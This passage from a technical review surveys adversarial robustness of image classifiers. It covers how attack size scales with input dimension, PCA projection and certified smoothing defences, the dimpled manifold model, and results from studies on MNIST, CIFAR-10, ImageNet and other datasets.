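The objection is weaker for the l2 balls that smoothing certifies on ImageNet. In one example, Tramèr and colleagues needed an l2 change of 19 to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple. That is about five times the largest radius that smoothing can certify with 100,000 samples at σ = 1. The cylinder's extra volume, however, comes from changes along the null space, which can be any length.

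Pfrommer and colleagues reply, in effect, that the discarded directions carry little information about the images and removing them lowers accuracy only slightly. This supports ignoring the null space for ordinary photographs, but it is weaker evidence about attacked images, which can vary far more in that space. Schuchardt and Günnemann claim less for their own method. They want to bound a model's actual robustness, and they leave open whether its invariances are desirable. On that reading, a large certified volume describes the classifier but does not show that it is better.

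Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) also tried to make networks less invariant. They added a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trained the main network to make that prediction impossible. Their proof that this works assumes that an attack does not make the ignored numbers more informative about the label. An attacker who draws a new object in the null space would violate that assumption.

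Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks on slightly rotated and shifted digits. This improved agreement with people, but networks trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained an MNIST network on ordinary adversarial examples and human-labeled invariance-based ones at the same time.

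| Training | Correct on ordinary adversarial examples | Correct on invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 80% |
| Ordinary adversarial examples only | 89% | 58% |
| Both kinds together | 79% | 71% |

Training on both kinds gave a better balance, although the network was still less accurate on invariance-based examples than one with no defence. With a fixed projection, such training cannot help in the discarded directions, because the later layers cannot recover what Uᵀ has removed. The designer can instead keep more directions, which reduces the volume bound, or limit the certified changes along the null space to lengths at which people still see the original class. That limit would have to come from experiments with human observers, since the proofs do not provide it.

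## Experiments that change the size of the input

Trained networks need not behave like the best or worst classifiers in the proofs, so researchers have resized datasets, trained networks at each size and measured how large an attack must be. Their results can be compared with two simple predictions. If the new pixels only copy old ones, the per-pixel distortion that an attacker needs can stay constant while the l2 distance grows with the side of the image. If the l2 distance stays constant, the per-pixel distortion falls as 1/d. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies d by 39, so the l2 distance could be 6.25 times as long in the first case, and the per-pixel distortion would fall 39-fold in the second.

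### Enlarging small images

An early test with a linear classifier came close to the copied-pixel prediction. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained the classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, once on 28 by 28 pixel MNIST images and once on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation. They added slight random noise to every pixel at both sizes, and the error rate was 2.7% both times. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took an l2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, a ratio of 6.7, compared with 7.1 for the side lengths. The per-pixel distortion fell only slightly, from 0.027 to 0.024, although d grew 51-fold.

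These changes are easy to see, and the classifier was strongly regularized, meaning that training penalized large weights. Tanay and Griffin also show that weaker regularization makes such a classifier easier to fool, so training affects the robustness of even a linear model.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested deep networks with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels. The image content and the number of network parameters stayed the same, and the layers changed only slightly. Accuracy on unattacked images did not depend on size, but under l-infinity attacks of 0.08% of the pixel range (about a fifth of one step on the 255-step scale), the share of images whose label changed rose with the square root of the input dimension. A network that averaged each block of copied pixels would have shown no rise.

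The same researchers then used adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the input in many small steps to raise the loss. Strong enough training removed the trend with input size, though accuracy began to fall at about the same point. Among adversarially trained networks of equal accuracy, vulnerability was about the same at every input size. Loss gradients were also larger on test images than on training images, and the gap grew as √d. Training seems to limit the gradient near the training images much more than elsewhere.

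Shafahi and colleagues saw a similar contrast for l2 attacks on their enlarged MNIST digits. Networks with ordinary training were more fragile at larger image sizes, but after adversarial training, the attack length needed for a given success rate doubled when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels a side, and again from 56 to 112, as their theorem allows.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56 by 56 digits (d = 3,136) with CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072). Both tasks have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater complexity of the photographs. Comparing datasets with different image sizes, such as MNIST and ImageNet, is therefore weak evidence about the effect of d.

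Robustness does not always fall steadily as the input grows. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, by interpolation and trained networks in the ordinary way. They measured the share of correctly classified images that kept their label under each of several attacks. This share generally fell as the images grew, but it was also low at the smallest sizes. Only the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they ran with the l2 norm, showed no drop at small sizes.

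Sun and colleagues suggest that networks overfit when the input is very small, and note that accuracy on unattacked images also fell at those sizes. Shrinking an image that much also discards information, whereas enlarging it only adds interpolated pixels. The results for very small and enlarged images may therefore have different causes.

### Shrinking large images

The earlier studies reviewed in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) usually enlarged images, which cannot show what a network does with real extra detail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also shrank images, using about 80,000 ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels in 12 broad classes. Vulnerability again rose with the input dimension d. With PGD training, however, the full-size images gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the shrunken ones, so the extra detail was useful.

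Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a much broader version of this experiment on three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

In one study, researchers shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained each network at one size. Three of the four architectures were convolutional: MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50. The fourth put a small trainable classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image encoder whose weights stayed fixed. Each architecture had four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, one that applied JPEG compression to the input and one that removed noise from it. Over three datasets and four sizes, this made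 192 networks.

The attack was PGD, tuned to find the smallest change that fools the network on each image. The main measure is the per-pixel distortion that is enough to fool a network on 90% of the test images it had classified correctly. The table lists this distortion, in millionths, for the most robust network at each input size.

| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Fall from 64 to 400 |
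|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 23-fold |

On Food-30, the root-mean-square change per colour value falls from 4.5 steps out of 255 to 1.9. On ResynthDB, it falls from 2.1 steps to less than half a step. The decline also holds at success rates other than 90%. All 32 combinations of architecture and training or defence on the two datasets show it when the smallest size is compared with the largest.

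Adversarial training produced the most robust network in every case except ResynthDB at 400 pixels, where CLIP with JPEG compression was the most robust. The 23-fold fall on ResynthDB is therefore between two different networks. When the architecture and defence stayed the same, the fall on that dataset ranged from 6-fold to more than 300-fold.

### Why the cube theorem does not explain the trend

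Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the unit cube predicts that per-pixel distortion falls, provided that no class has too high a peak density. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this condition on smaller versions of their images, from 32 to 96 pixels a side. They generated at least 30,000 altered copies for each class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals, then fitted a box aligned with the PCA directions around all the copies.

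They report the volume V of the box as λ = −ln(V)/d. A more intuitive quantity is e^(−λ), the geometric mean of the box's side lengths, on a scale where the cube of valid images has sides of 1. These are averages over classes:

| Dataset | λ at 32 pixels | λ at 96 pixels | Mean side at 32 pixels | Mean side at 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
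| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

A class that fits in a box of volume V has a peak density of at least 1/V, or e^(λd). With this density, the guaranteed share of vulnerable images at a per-pixel distortion of γ is at most

1 − exp(−d(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(dγ)).

For large d, this is positive only if γ exceeds about λ/π, which is about 0.25 when λ = 0.80. Replacing an image with uniform grey causes a per-pixel distortion of at most 0.25, so the theorem would apply only to attacks at least as large as erasing the picture. The attacks in the experiments typically cause a distortion between a millionth and a ten-thousandth.

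It is less certain that λ grows with image size than that it fails to fit the theorem. At 96 pixels a side, d is 27,648, almost as large as the number of images per class, so PCA underestimates the spread of the data in the directions where it varies least. For 30,000 independent Gaussian samples, this error alone would raise λ by about 0.4 between 32 and 96 pixels. The measured λ rose by 1.4 to 2.1, but the samples in VegSeed and Food-30 were altered copies of a few hundred originals per class, so the true error may be larger. The bound is already uninformative at 32 pixels, where the number of images is nearly ten times d.

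The class boxes also shrank relative to a box around the whole dataset. For VegSeed, the mean side of a class box was 69% of the dataset's at 32 pixels and 55% at 96. The boxes can still overlap, so this does not show that the classes are separated, which robustness also requires.

### The same results as l2 distances

Per-pixel distortion can fall while the l2 distance to a successful attack grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not report l2 distances, but these can be calculated from the per-pixel distortion they report. Multiplying it by the input dimension d and taking the square root gives the l2 distance sufficient for a successful attack on 90% of images. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30, this distance is √(0.000316 × 12,288) = 1.97 at 64 pixels, where d is 12,288, and 5.22 at 400 pixels, where d is 480,000.

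The table lists these calculated distances for several networks. The last column shows the distance at 64 pixels multiplied by 6.25, the factor by which copying pixels would allow the distance to grow.

| Dataset and network | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Copied-pixel prediction for 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, MobileNet, ordinary training | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 2.4 |
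| Food-30, ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 | 12.3 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet, adversarial training | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 4.1 |
| ResynthDB, MobileNet, adversarial training | 0.93 | 1.36 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 5.8 |
| VegSeed, most robust network at each size | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 | 17.9 |

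On Food-30, the l2 distance was larger at 400 pixels than at 64 for all 16 combinations of architecture and training or defence. On ResynthDB, it grew for all eight EfficientNet and CLIP combinations, fell for seven of the eight MobileNet and ResNet-50 combinations, and stayed the same for the eighth, MobileNet with JPEG compression. The distance for the most robust network at each size grew on all three datasets, though only from 0.93 to 1.22 on ResynthDB.

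Larger images brought errors closer relative to the size of the image, but not generally in absolute l2 distance. On ResynthDB, errors were closer by both measures for some networks. A certified l2 radius is an absolute distance, so a fall in per-pixel distortion is not by itself a reason to expect that radius to shrink.

No network came near the copied-pixel prediction of 6.25-fold growth in l2 distance. The largest growth on Food-30 or ResynthDB was 2.8-fold. A classifier for 400-pixel images could reach the predicted growth by averaging each image down to 64 pixels and then running the 64-pixel network. Averaging never increases the per-pixel distortion of a change, so an attacker would need at least as much per-pixel distortion as against the 64-pixel network alone. The combined classifier would also keep that network's accuracy, apart from any difference between averaging and the interpolation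 used in the experiment.

The fall in per-pixel distortion therefore comes from what networks learn to do with the added detail, and a larger input does not force it on every classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that networks for small images were typically less accurate on unattacked images, so shrinking the input first would usually lower that accuracy.

### Attacks that aim for a chosen label

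An attacker who wants one particular wrong label must make a larger change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. Their proof first expands the chosen label's region until it covers half the cube. If the region starts with a share V of the volume, this expansion takes an l2 distance of at most √(ln(1/V)/π), which is 1.04 for one of 30 equal regions. This bound does not depend on d, so the extra change per pixel needed to reach the chosen label goes to zero as d grows. Like the original theorem, this one assumes a limit on the density, and real image classes appear to violate that limit.

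In the experiments, the extra per-pixel distortion needed to choose the label did shrink as the images grew. On Food-30, the 90% threshold for a chosen label exceeded the ordinary threshold by 805 millionths at 64 pixels and by 92 millionths at 400. In l2 distance, the gap grew from 1.7 to 3.2, while the ratio of the two thresholds fell from 1.9 to 1.6. Choosing the label therefore took more extra distance in the larger images, but less relative to the distance of an ordinary attack.

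### What else changed with the number of pixels

Shrinking an image removes detail as well as coordinates. This matters most for ResynthDB, because the traces that distinguish one image generator from another may be faint and fine. A network given images only 64 pixels a side has to use coarser cues, which take a larger change to alter. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise suggest that the effect is stronger where classification relies on weak cues. That would explain why the l2 distance fell for some networks on this dataset and for none on Food-30, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

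The CLIP networks are a special case because their encoder accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels. The researchers therefore resized every input to that size after shrinking it, so the encoder received 150,528 numbers whether the attacked image had 64 or 400 pixels a side. The per-pixel distortion needed against the ordinary CLIP network on Food-30 still fell 6.5-fold as the attacked image grew. A larger encoder input cannot be the cause, so the remaining possible causes are the added detail, the attacker's greater freedom and the resizing itself.

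Adversarial training may have been weaker for larger images. The training attack took at most 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step had an l2 length of 0.01, as is usual for l2 attacks, no training example could move by more than 2.0. That limit is a per-pixel distortion of 326 millionths for images 64 pixels wide, but only 8 millionths for images 400 pixels wide. Networks for large images would then have trained against attacks that were much weaker per pixel, which could explain part of the fall in per-pixel distortion.

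The networks were also tested on different images. Each was attacked only on the images it had classified correctly. If a network for small images was less accurate, those may have been mainly the easy ones, which would make small images look more robust than they are.

An attack also gives only an upper bound on robustness, and none of these experiments computed certificates. This bound may be looser at one input size than at another, especially for networks that compress their input as JPEG, because the rounding in JPEG leaves a gradient-based attack with little useful gradient information.

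Rounding colour values to 256 levels causes an average per-pixel distortion of about 1.3 millionths. At 400 pixels, 13 of the 16 ResynthDB results are below that figure. Many of those perturbations would probably be lost if the image were saved in a standard format, although they still show how close the decision boundary is.

### One network tested at several sizes

Training a separate network for each size lets the quality of training vary with d. Singh, Croce and Hein (*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, 2023) avoided this by training networks at 224 pixels a side and testing them at other sizes without retraining. Contrary to the usual trend, all the networks they tested were most robust to l-infinity attacks at 256 or 288 pixels, above their training size.

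The table shows one of their largest networks under attacks of up to 4 steps out of 255. The last column is the attacked accuracy divided by the unattacked accuracy.

| Test size | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 pixels | 74.1% | 53.0% | 72% |
| 224 pixels | 75.9% | 56.1% | 74% |
| 256 pixels | 76.9% | 57.3% | 75% |
| 288 pixels | 77.7% | 57.2% | 74% |
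| 320 pixels | 77.2% | 56.6% | 73% |

Most of the gain comes from better accuracy on unattacked images. The share of correct answers that survive the attack hardly changes, whereas the √d trend would predict a fall. If vulnerability grew with √d, a 4-step attack at 288 pixels would do as much damage as a 5.1-step attack at 224. Interpolating between the 4-step and 6-step results at 224 pixels gives an accuracy of about 49% for such an attack, well below the 57.2% measured at 288 pixels. The advantage disappears for stronger attacks. With a limit of 8 steps, accuracy was 30.4% at 224 pixels, 31.0% at 256 and 27.9% at 320.

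In l2 attacks, a fixed budget becomes weaker per pixel as the image grows, but a budget that grows with √d lets the attacker concentrate a larger total change on a few pixels. Singh and colleagues discuss which comparison is fair and use the growing budget, which is 2.0 for images 224 pixels wide and 2.57 for images 288 pixels wide. Robust accuracy rose only marginally at larger sizes and stayed very stable for their modified architectures. Since the budget grew in proportion to the image's width, stable accuracy means that the l2 distance to a successful attack grew at about the same rate, which is consistent with the copied-pixel prediction.

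These networks benefited from strong adversarial training on ImageNet, which has over a million training images, while VegSeed has 3,600. The range of sizes was also narrow. Going from 224 to 288 pixels multiplies d by only 1.65, compared with 39 in the experiment of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. None of the networks trained on the larger images, so the results do not show whether doing so would have made them rely on finer and more fragile detail.

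## Attack experiments on the directions a projection removes

Real photographs hardly vary in most of the directions an attacker can use. Projection is usually meant to make a classifier harder to fool by removing these directions, which attacks are thought to exploit. However, the l2 distance to the nearest error stays the same if an equally short change along the kept directions also works. Researchers have tested how much attacks depend on particular directions by restricting attacks to those directions and measuring how much larger the change must then be.

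### An attack confined to low-variance directions

Pfrommer and colleagues attacked networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN using only the lowest-ranked PCA directions. For CIFAR-10, they excluded the 620 directions that hold 99% of the variance, which left 2,452 of the 3,072 directions for the attack. For SVHN, they excluded the directions that hold 95% of the variance.

The attacker knew the network's weights and used PGD with an l-infinity limit. The perturbation had to stay in the low-variance directions, but clipping each colour value to its limit would move it out of them. After each step, the researchers therefore solved an optimization problem to find a perturbation that stayed in those directions, respected the limit and gave a valid image.

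The target was a Wide ResNet, a standard image network, trained on images with added noise (σ = 0.15). Over 100 test images, the confined attack needed an l-infinity limit roughly four times as large to succeed about as often as unrestricted PGD. Random changes of the same size succeeded much less often. The altered images were still easy to recognise at a limit of 32/255, so they count as adversarial examples and show that an undefended network can be fooled through directions that contribute almost nothing to the picture.

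In a second experiment, Pfrommer and colleagues also let the attacker change the image along the kept directions, up to a limit on the l2 length of that part of the change. They used 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 noisy copies of each. Each cell gives the accuracy under attack for ordinary smoothing, then for projected smoothing.

| l-infinity limit | No kept part | Kept part up to 0.25 | Kept part up to 0.5 | Kept part up to 1.0 |
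|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 76%, 79% | 65%, 69% | 54%, 58% | 34%, 35% |
| 16 steps | 71%, 79% | 60%, 69% | 50%, 58% | 28%, 35% |
| 32 steps | 59%, 79% | 50%, 69% | 39%, 58% | 20%, 35% |

When an attack changes only the discarded directions, projected smoothing scores 79% at every limit, because the classifier ignores those directions. Adding a change of length 1.0 in the kept directions lowers the score to 35%. Ordinary smoothing still scores 59% against changes of up to 32 steps in the discarded directions, even though these changes can have an l2 length of up to 7. An attacker limited to a fixed l2 length would therefore do better to change the input along the kept directions.

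Projection helped most against large changes. It raised accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points at a limit of 32 steps, but by only 1 to 4 points at 8 steps. These accuracies are upper bounds, and smoothed classifiers are difficult to attack well.

### What it costs to lose directions

An attacker restricted to some directions always needs a larger budget, so the factor of four should be compared with a baseline. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* provides one. The researchers drew a random subspace for each image, confined PGD to it and recorded how often the network mislabeled the image after the attack. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images.

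When an attack was confined to a subspace with m of the d directions and its lp norm was limited to a fixed budget, its success depended almost entirely on the budget multiplied by (m/d)^(1 − 1/p). The multiplier is √(m/d) for l2 attacks and m/d for l-infinity attacks. The relationship holds only partly for l1 attacks.

A linear classifier explains the pattern. Suppose the attacker may change only m of the d coordinates, chosen at random. An l2 attack lowers the score by at most the budget times the l2 norm of those m weights, which is typically about √(m/d) of the full norm. An l-infinity attack lowers it by at most the budget times the sum of their absolute values, which is typically about m/d of the full sum. To lower the score as much as an attack on all d coordinates, the budget therefore has to grow by a factor of about √(d/m) for l2 and d/m for l-infinity.

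| Share of directions available | Increase in l2 budget | Increase in l-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.12 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 10 times | 100 times |

In the experiments, attack success fell sharply only when the attacker could use fewer than about 10% of the directions. Undefended networks can be fooled by such small changes that an attacker who can't use most directions can still succeed within an ordinary perturbation budget.

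The low-variance attack on CIFAR-10 could use 80% of the directions, but its l-infinity budget had to grow by a factor of four. With a random 80% of the coordinates, the budget would have had to grow by a factor of only about 1.25. The low-variance directions were therefore less useful to the attacker than an equal number of random ones.

For a rough estimate, assume that the classifier is nearly linear around the image and that its gradient is spread evenly over the pixels. If the attack confined to the discarded directions needs four times the budget, the part of the gradient in those directions has about a quarter of the full length, or a sixteenth of the squared length. Removing it would increase the l2 distance to the decision boundary by only about 3%. However, the confined attack took 5 steps and the unrestricted one took 40, so a better search might have needed less than four times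 the budget. If it needed only twice the budget, the increase would be 15%.

This estimate applies to one network trained on noisy images, and an ordinary network may depend on the discarded directions much more.

### Decision boundaries that follow the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, suggest why networks are fragile in these directions. They picture all photographs as lying on a horizontal sheet halfway up a box, with patches of two classes arranged like a chessboard. When they trained a network on such data, its boundary followed the sheet closely, dipping just below the patches of one class and rising just above the patches of the other. An attacker can therefore change a photograph's label by pushing it a short way up or down, off the sheet. Vertical walls between the patches would also separate the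 classes, but would leave each photograph far from the boundary.

In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. The network's decision boundary starts in a random position, and early training pulls it close to the sheet on which the photographs lie. Later training makes shallow dimples in the boundary that put each photograph on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough if the network's score changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet. This steepness makes the classes easier to fit but leaves misclassified inputs close to the photographs. On this account, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

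Small networks trained on lines and planes showed both phases clearly. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. This fits the account, but the distance was already small before training, and distance alone does not give the direction of the nearest error.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a related result for a network with one hidden layer. They assume that the training images lie exactly in a subspace that leaves ℓ of the d directions unused, and that training changes only the weights into the hidden units. Training leaves the weights in the unused directions at their random starting values, as it does in a linear classifier.

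An attacker can build a perturbation from these leftover weights. Some hidden units push the score towards the current label and others push it away. The attacker adds up the leftover weights of the units that push away from the label and subtracts those of the units that push towards it. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the change to one unit barely affects the others. The same direction works for many images.

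Melamed and colleagues prove that the perturbation needs an l2 length of at most

(11.3 s / a) × √(d/ℓ),

where s is the magnitude of the network's score for the image and a is the share of hidden units that are active and push towards the other label. The bound depends on the proportion of unused directions. If d doubles while that proportion, s and a stay the same, the bound does not shrink. The perturbation becomes smaller only relative to the image, whose length typically grows as √d.

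The theorem also requires far more unused directions than hidden units. With 2,622 unused directions out of 3,072, it covers networks with at most seven hidden units. Photographs lie near a flat subspace rather than exactly in one. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 PCA directions capture 95% of CIFAR-10's variance, and reaching 99% takes 620. Training on photographs therefore still changes the weights slightly in the low-variance directions.

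Their remedies are to start from smaller random weights or to penalise large weights during training. Either makes the network more robust in the unused directions without projection.

### Comparing off-manifold attacks with chance

Shamir and colleagues also tested their account on real images. They approximated the manifold of photographs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. Small changes to that list show how the image can vary along the manifold. They then ran three types of l2 attack, which could change the image in any direction, only along the manifold, or only off it.

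Attacks restricted to directions along the manifold had to be about four to six times as long as unrestricted attacks, while those restricted to off-manifold directions had to be only 1% to 3% longer. Nearly all directions are off the manifold, so this difference is not by itself strong evidence that attackers depend on them. The last column gives the increase in length that the square-root rule predicts for attacks restricted to the same number of random directions.

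| Dataset | Manifold directions / all directions | l2 distance, any direction | Increase along the manifold | Increase expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 1.01 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 0.30 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 0.15 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

The MNIST and ImageNet networks were easier to fool along the manifold than along the same number of random directions, and only the CIFAR-10 network was harder to fool. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern in the angles of unrestricted perturbations, and suggest that MNIST is unusual because even a linear classifier does well on it. For the other two datasets, the number of off-manifold directions explains most of the effect, even if the boundary has no special tendency to follow the data.

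The autoencoder also only roughly approximates the manifold. Its reconstructions were on average 7.9 away from the original CIFAR-10 images and 38.8 away from the original ImageNet images, while attacks needed changes of only 0.30 and 0.15. The squared errors reported for the same autoencoders imply smaller distances, about 0.55 and 3.9, but these are still larger than the changes the attacks needed. For each dataset, the researchers trained the autoencoder on only two classes, such as planes and cars.

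Even if chance explains the ratios, an attacker who must stay on the manifold needs a larger change. For these undefended networks, a projection that kept only the manifold directions might increase the l2 distance an attack needs severalfold. A fixed linear projection cannot keep exactly those directions, because the manifold is curved.

### Errors on the manifold

Projection cannot remove adversarial examples that are realistic images. Gilmer and colleagues give a clear example with concentric spheres, where the data manifold is known exactly and their search found errors on it.

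For photographs, the main evidence comes from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019), which found adversarial examples both on and off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues cite this paper in support of the off-manifold account, arguing that errors on the manifold are ordinary failures to generalise to new images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, take the same finding as proof that the off-manifold account is incomplete. The distinction doesn't matter for a certificate, because either kind of error limits the radius.

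When Shamir and colleagues confined an attack on a CIFAR-10 plane to the manifold, the attack recoloured the plane and shortened its wings, making it look more like a bird. On ImageNet, however, the on-manifold changes were too small to alter an image's appearance, with an average l2 length of 0.85, or about half a step per colour value. If a projection kept all the directions of these changes and left the rest of the network unchanged, the same attacks would still work.

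Researchers also disagree about whether small perturbations carry information about the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) perturbed each training image towards a wrong class and labelled it with that class. A new network trained only on these images still classified many ordinary test images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain features that predict the label but that people overlook. Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, in which the perturbed images form a shifted sheet and the new decision boundary ends up close to the old one.

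If Ilyas and colleagues are right, discarding the directions that contain these features should reduce accuracy. PCA projection reduces accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, so most of the useful features there must either lie in the kept directions or duplicate information in them.

### The dimension of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images that look like noise to people. To sample this set for CIFAR-10, they started from random noise and changed it step by step until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9.

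They measured the dimension of the samples by the participation ratio, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the PCA directions. The ratio is 1.02 for a cloud of points in the plane with standard deviations of 3 and 0.3, and 2 for a round cloud.

| Images | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
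| Samples from an ordinary network's class region | About 3,060 | Over 130,000 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under l-infinity attacks tended to have class regions of lower dimension. The most robust networks still had regions of about 250 dimensions, and a few of their samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region which extends in nearly every direction must pass close to any image, so robustness requires class regions with far fewer dimensions.

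The sampling method may produce part of this correlation. Sampling starts from random noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A fragile network reaches a probability of 0.9 after a small change, so the samples stay close to the noise and keep its high dimension. A robust network requires larger changes, which are more likely to give the samples a common structure. The measured dimension would then partly result from fragility.

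The distance to an error depends on where the class regions lie as well as on their dimension, so a high dimension alone does not make a classifier fragile. For example, a classifier that uses only the first pixel has class regions of the full dimension, yet small l-infinity attacks rarely change its label on evenly spread images, though it is useless for photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues want networks to stop assigning classes to images that look nothing like photographs. Projection also works against this goal, because a projected classifier assigns an image the same class however much the image changes in the discarded directions. Projection might still make a classifier more robust, but not by shrinking the class regions to the dimension of natural images.

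The directions a projection keeps may not suit the network well, either. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of each class region with the PCA directions that hold 90% of the variance in natural images. The overlap was no greater than chance for ordinary networks and only slightly greater for the most robust ones.

### Projection defences before certificates

Researchers first used projection as an empirical defence. Pfrommer and colleagues credit *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2018) with the first attempt to improve robustness by projecting images onto the leading PCA directions.

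Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2019), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks Through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, instead passed images through one autoencoder that removed noise and another that reduced the number of dimensions. Accuracy rose substantially under the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step. This is weak evidence of robustness because attacks with many steps often succeed where single-step attacks fail.

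A third defence, proposed in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018), kept only the largest discrete cosine transform coefficients of each image to protect against attacks that change a small number of pixels. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke it with an adaptive attack, which is one designed for a particular defence.

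Adapting an attack to a fixed linear projection is simple. The attacker treats the projection as the network's first layer, computes the gradient through it and searches in the kept directions. In the defence of Bafna and colleagues, however, the coefficients kept depend on the image. An attacker may therefore be able to change which coefficients are kept as well as their values, so no direction is guaranteed to have no effect. The same is generally true of autoencoders, which are nonlinear.

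Pfrommer and colleagues say that this defence's failure directly motivated their certified method, whose guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the method works.

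## Certification experiments with reduced inputs

Certificates give stronger evidence about the effects of projection than attack experiments do. Researchers have certified classifiers that project an image, encode it or split it into smaller images. The reported gains range from a few percentage points of accuracy to thousands of orders of magnitude in volume, and much of this spread arises because the studies use different measures.

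### Certified volume on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Pfrommer and colleagues kept 450 PCA directions for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN, then compared projected smoothing with four other smoothing methods. The table gives each method's accuracy without attack and its certified volume for the median correctly classified image, written as a power of ten.

| Method | Certified region | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN volume |
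|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | Cylinder within the cube of valid images | 85.8% | −3,175 | 91.4% | −1,578 |
| Ordinary smoothing | l2 ball | 87.8% | −4,377 | 92.6% | −4,280 |
| ANCER | Ellipsoid | 87.4% | −3,881 | 91.2% | −4,031 |
| l-infinity smoothing | Cube | 85.4% | −6,102 | 92.6% | −6,171 |
| l1 smoothing | l1 ball | 83.8% | −9,573 | 93.0% | −9,573 |

ANCER chooses the shape of the noise separately for each image, which makes its certificates invalid in the form tested here. Pfrommer and colleagues included it as a generous upper limit on what such methods could achieve, and projected smoothing still exceeded it by 706 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and 2,453 on SVHN.

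Compared with ordinary smoothing, projection lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points on SVHN. It raised the certified volume by 1,202 and 2,702 orders of magnitude, respectively. Inputs in both datasets have 3,072 dimensions, so the gain per dimension is a factor of 10^(1202/3072), or about 2.5, on CIFAR-10 and about 7.6 on SVHN. A cube with the certified volume would have sides of 0.093 instead of 0.038 on CIFAR-10, and 0.31 instead of 0.040 on SVHN.

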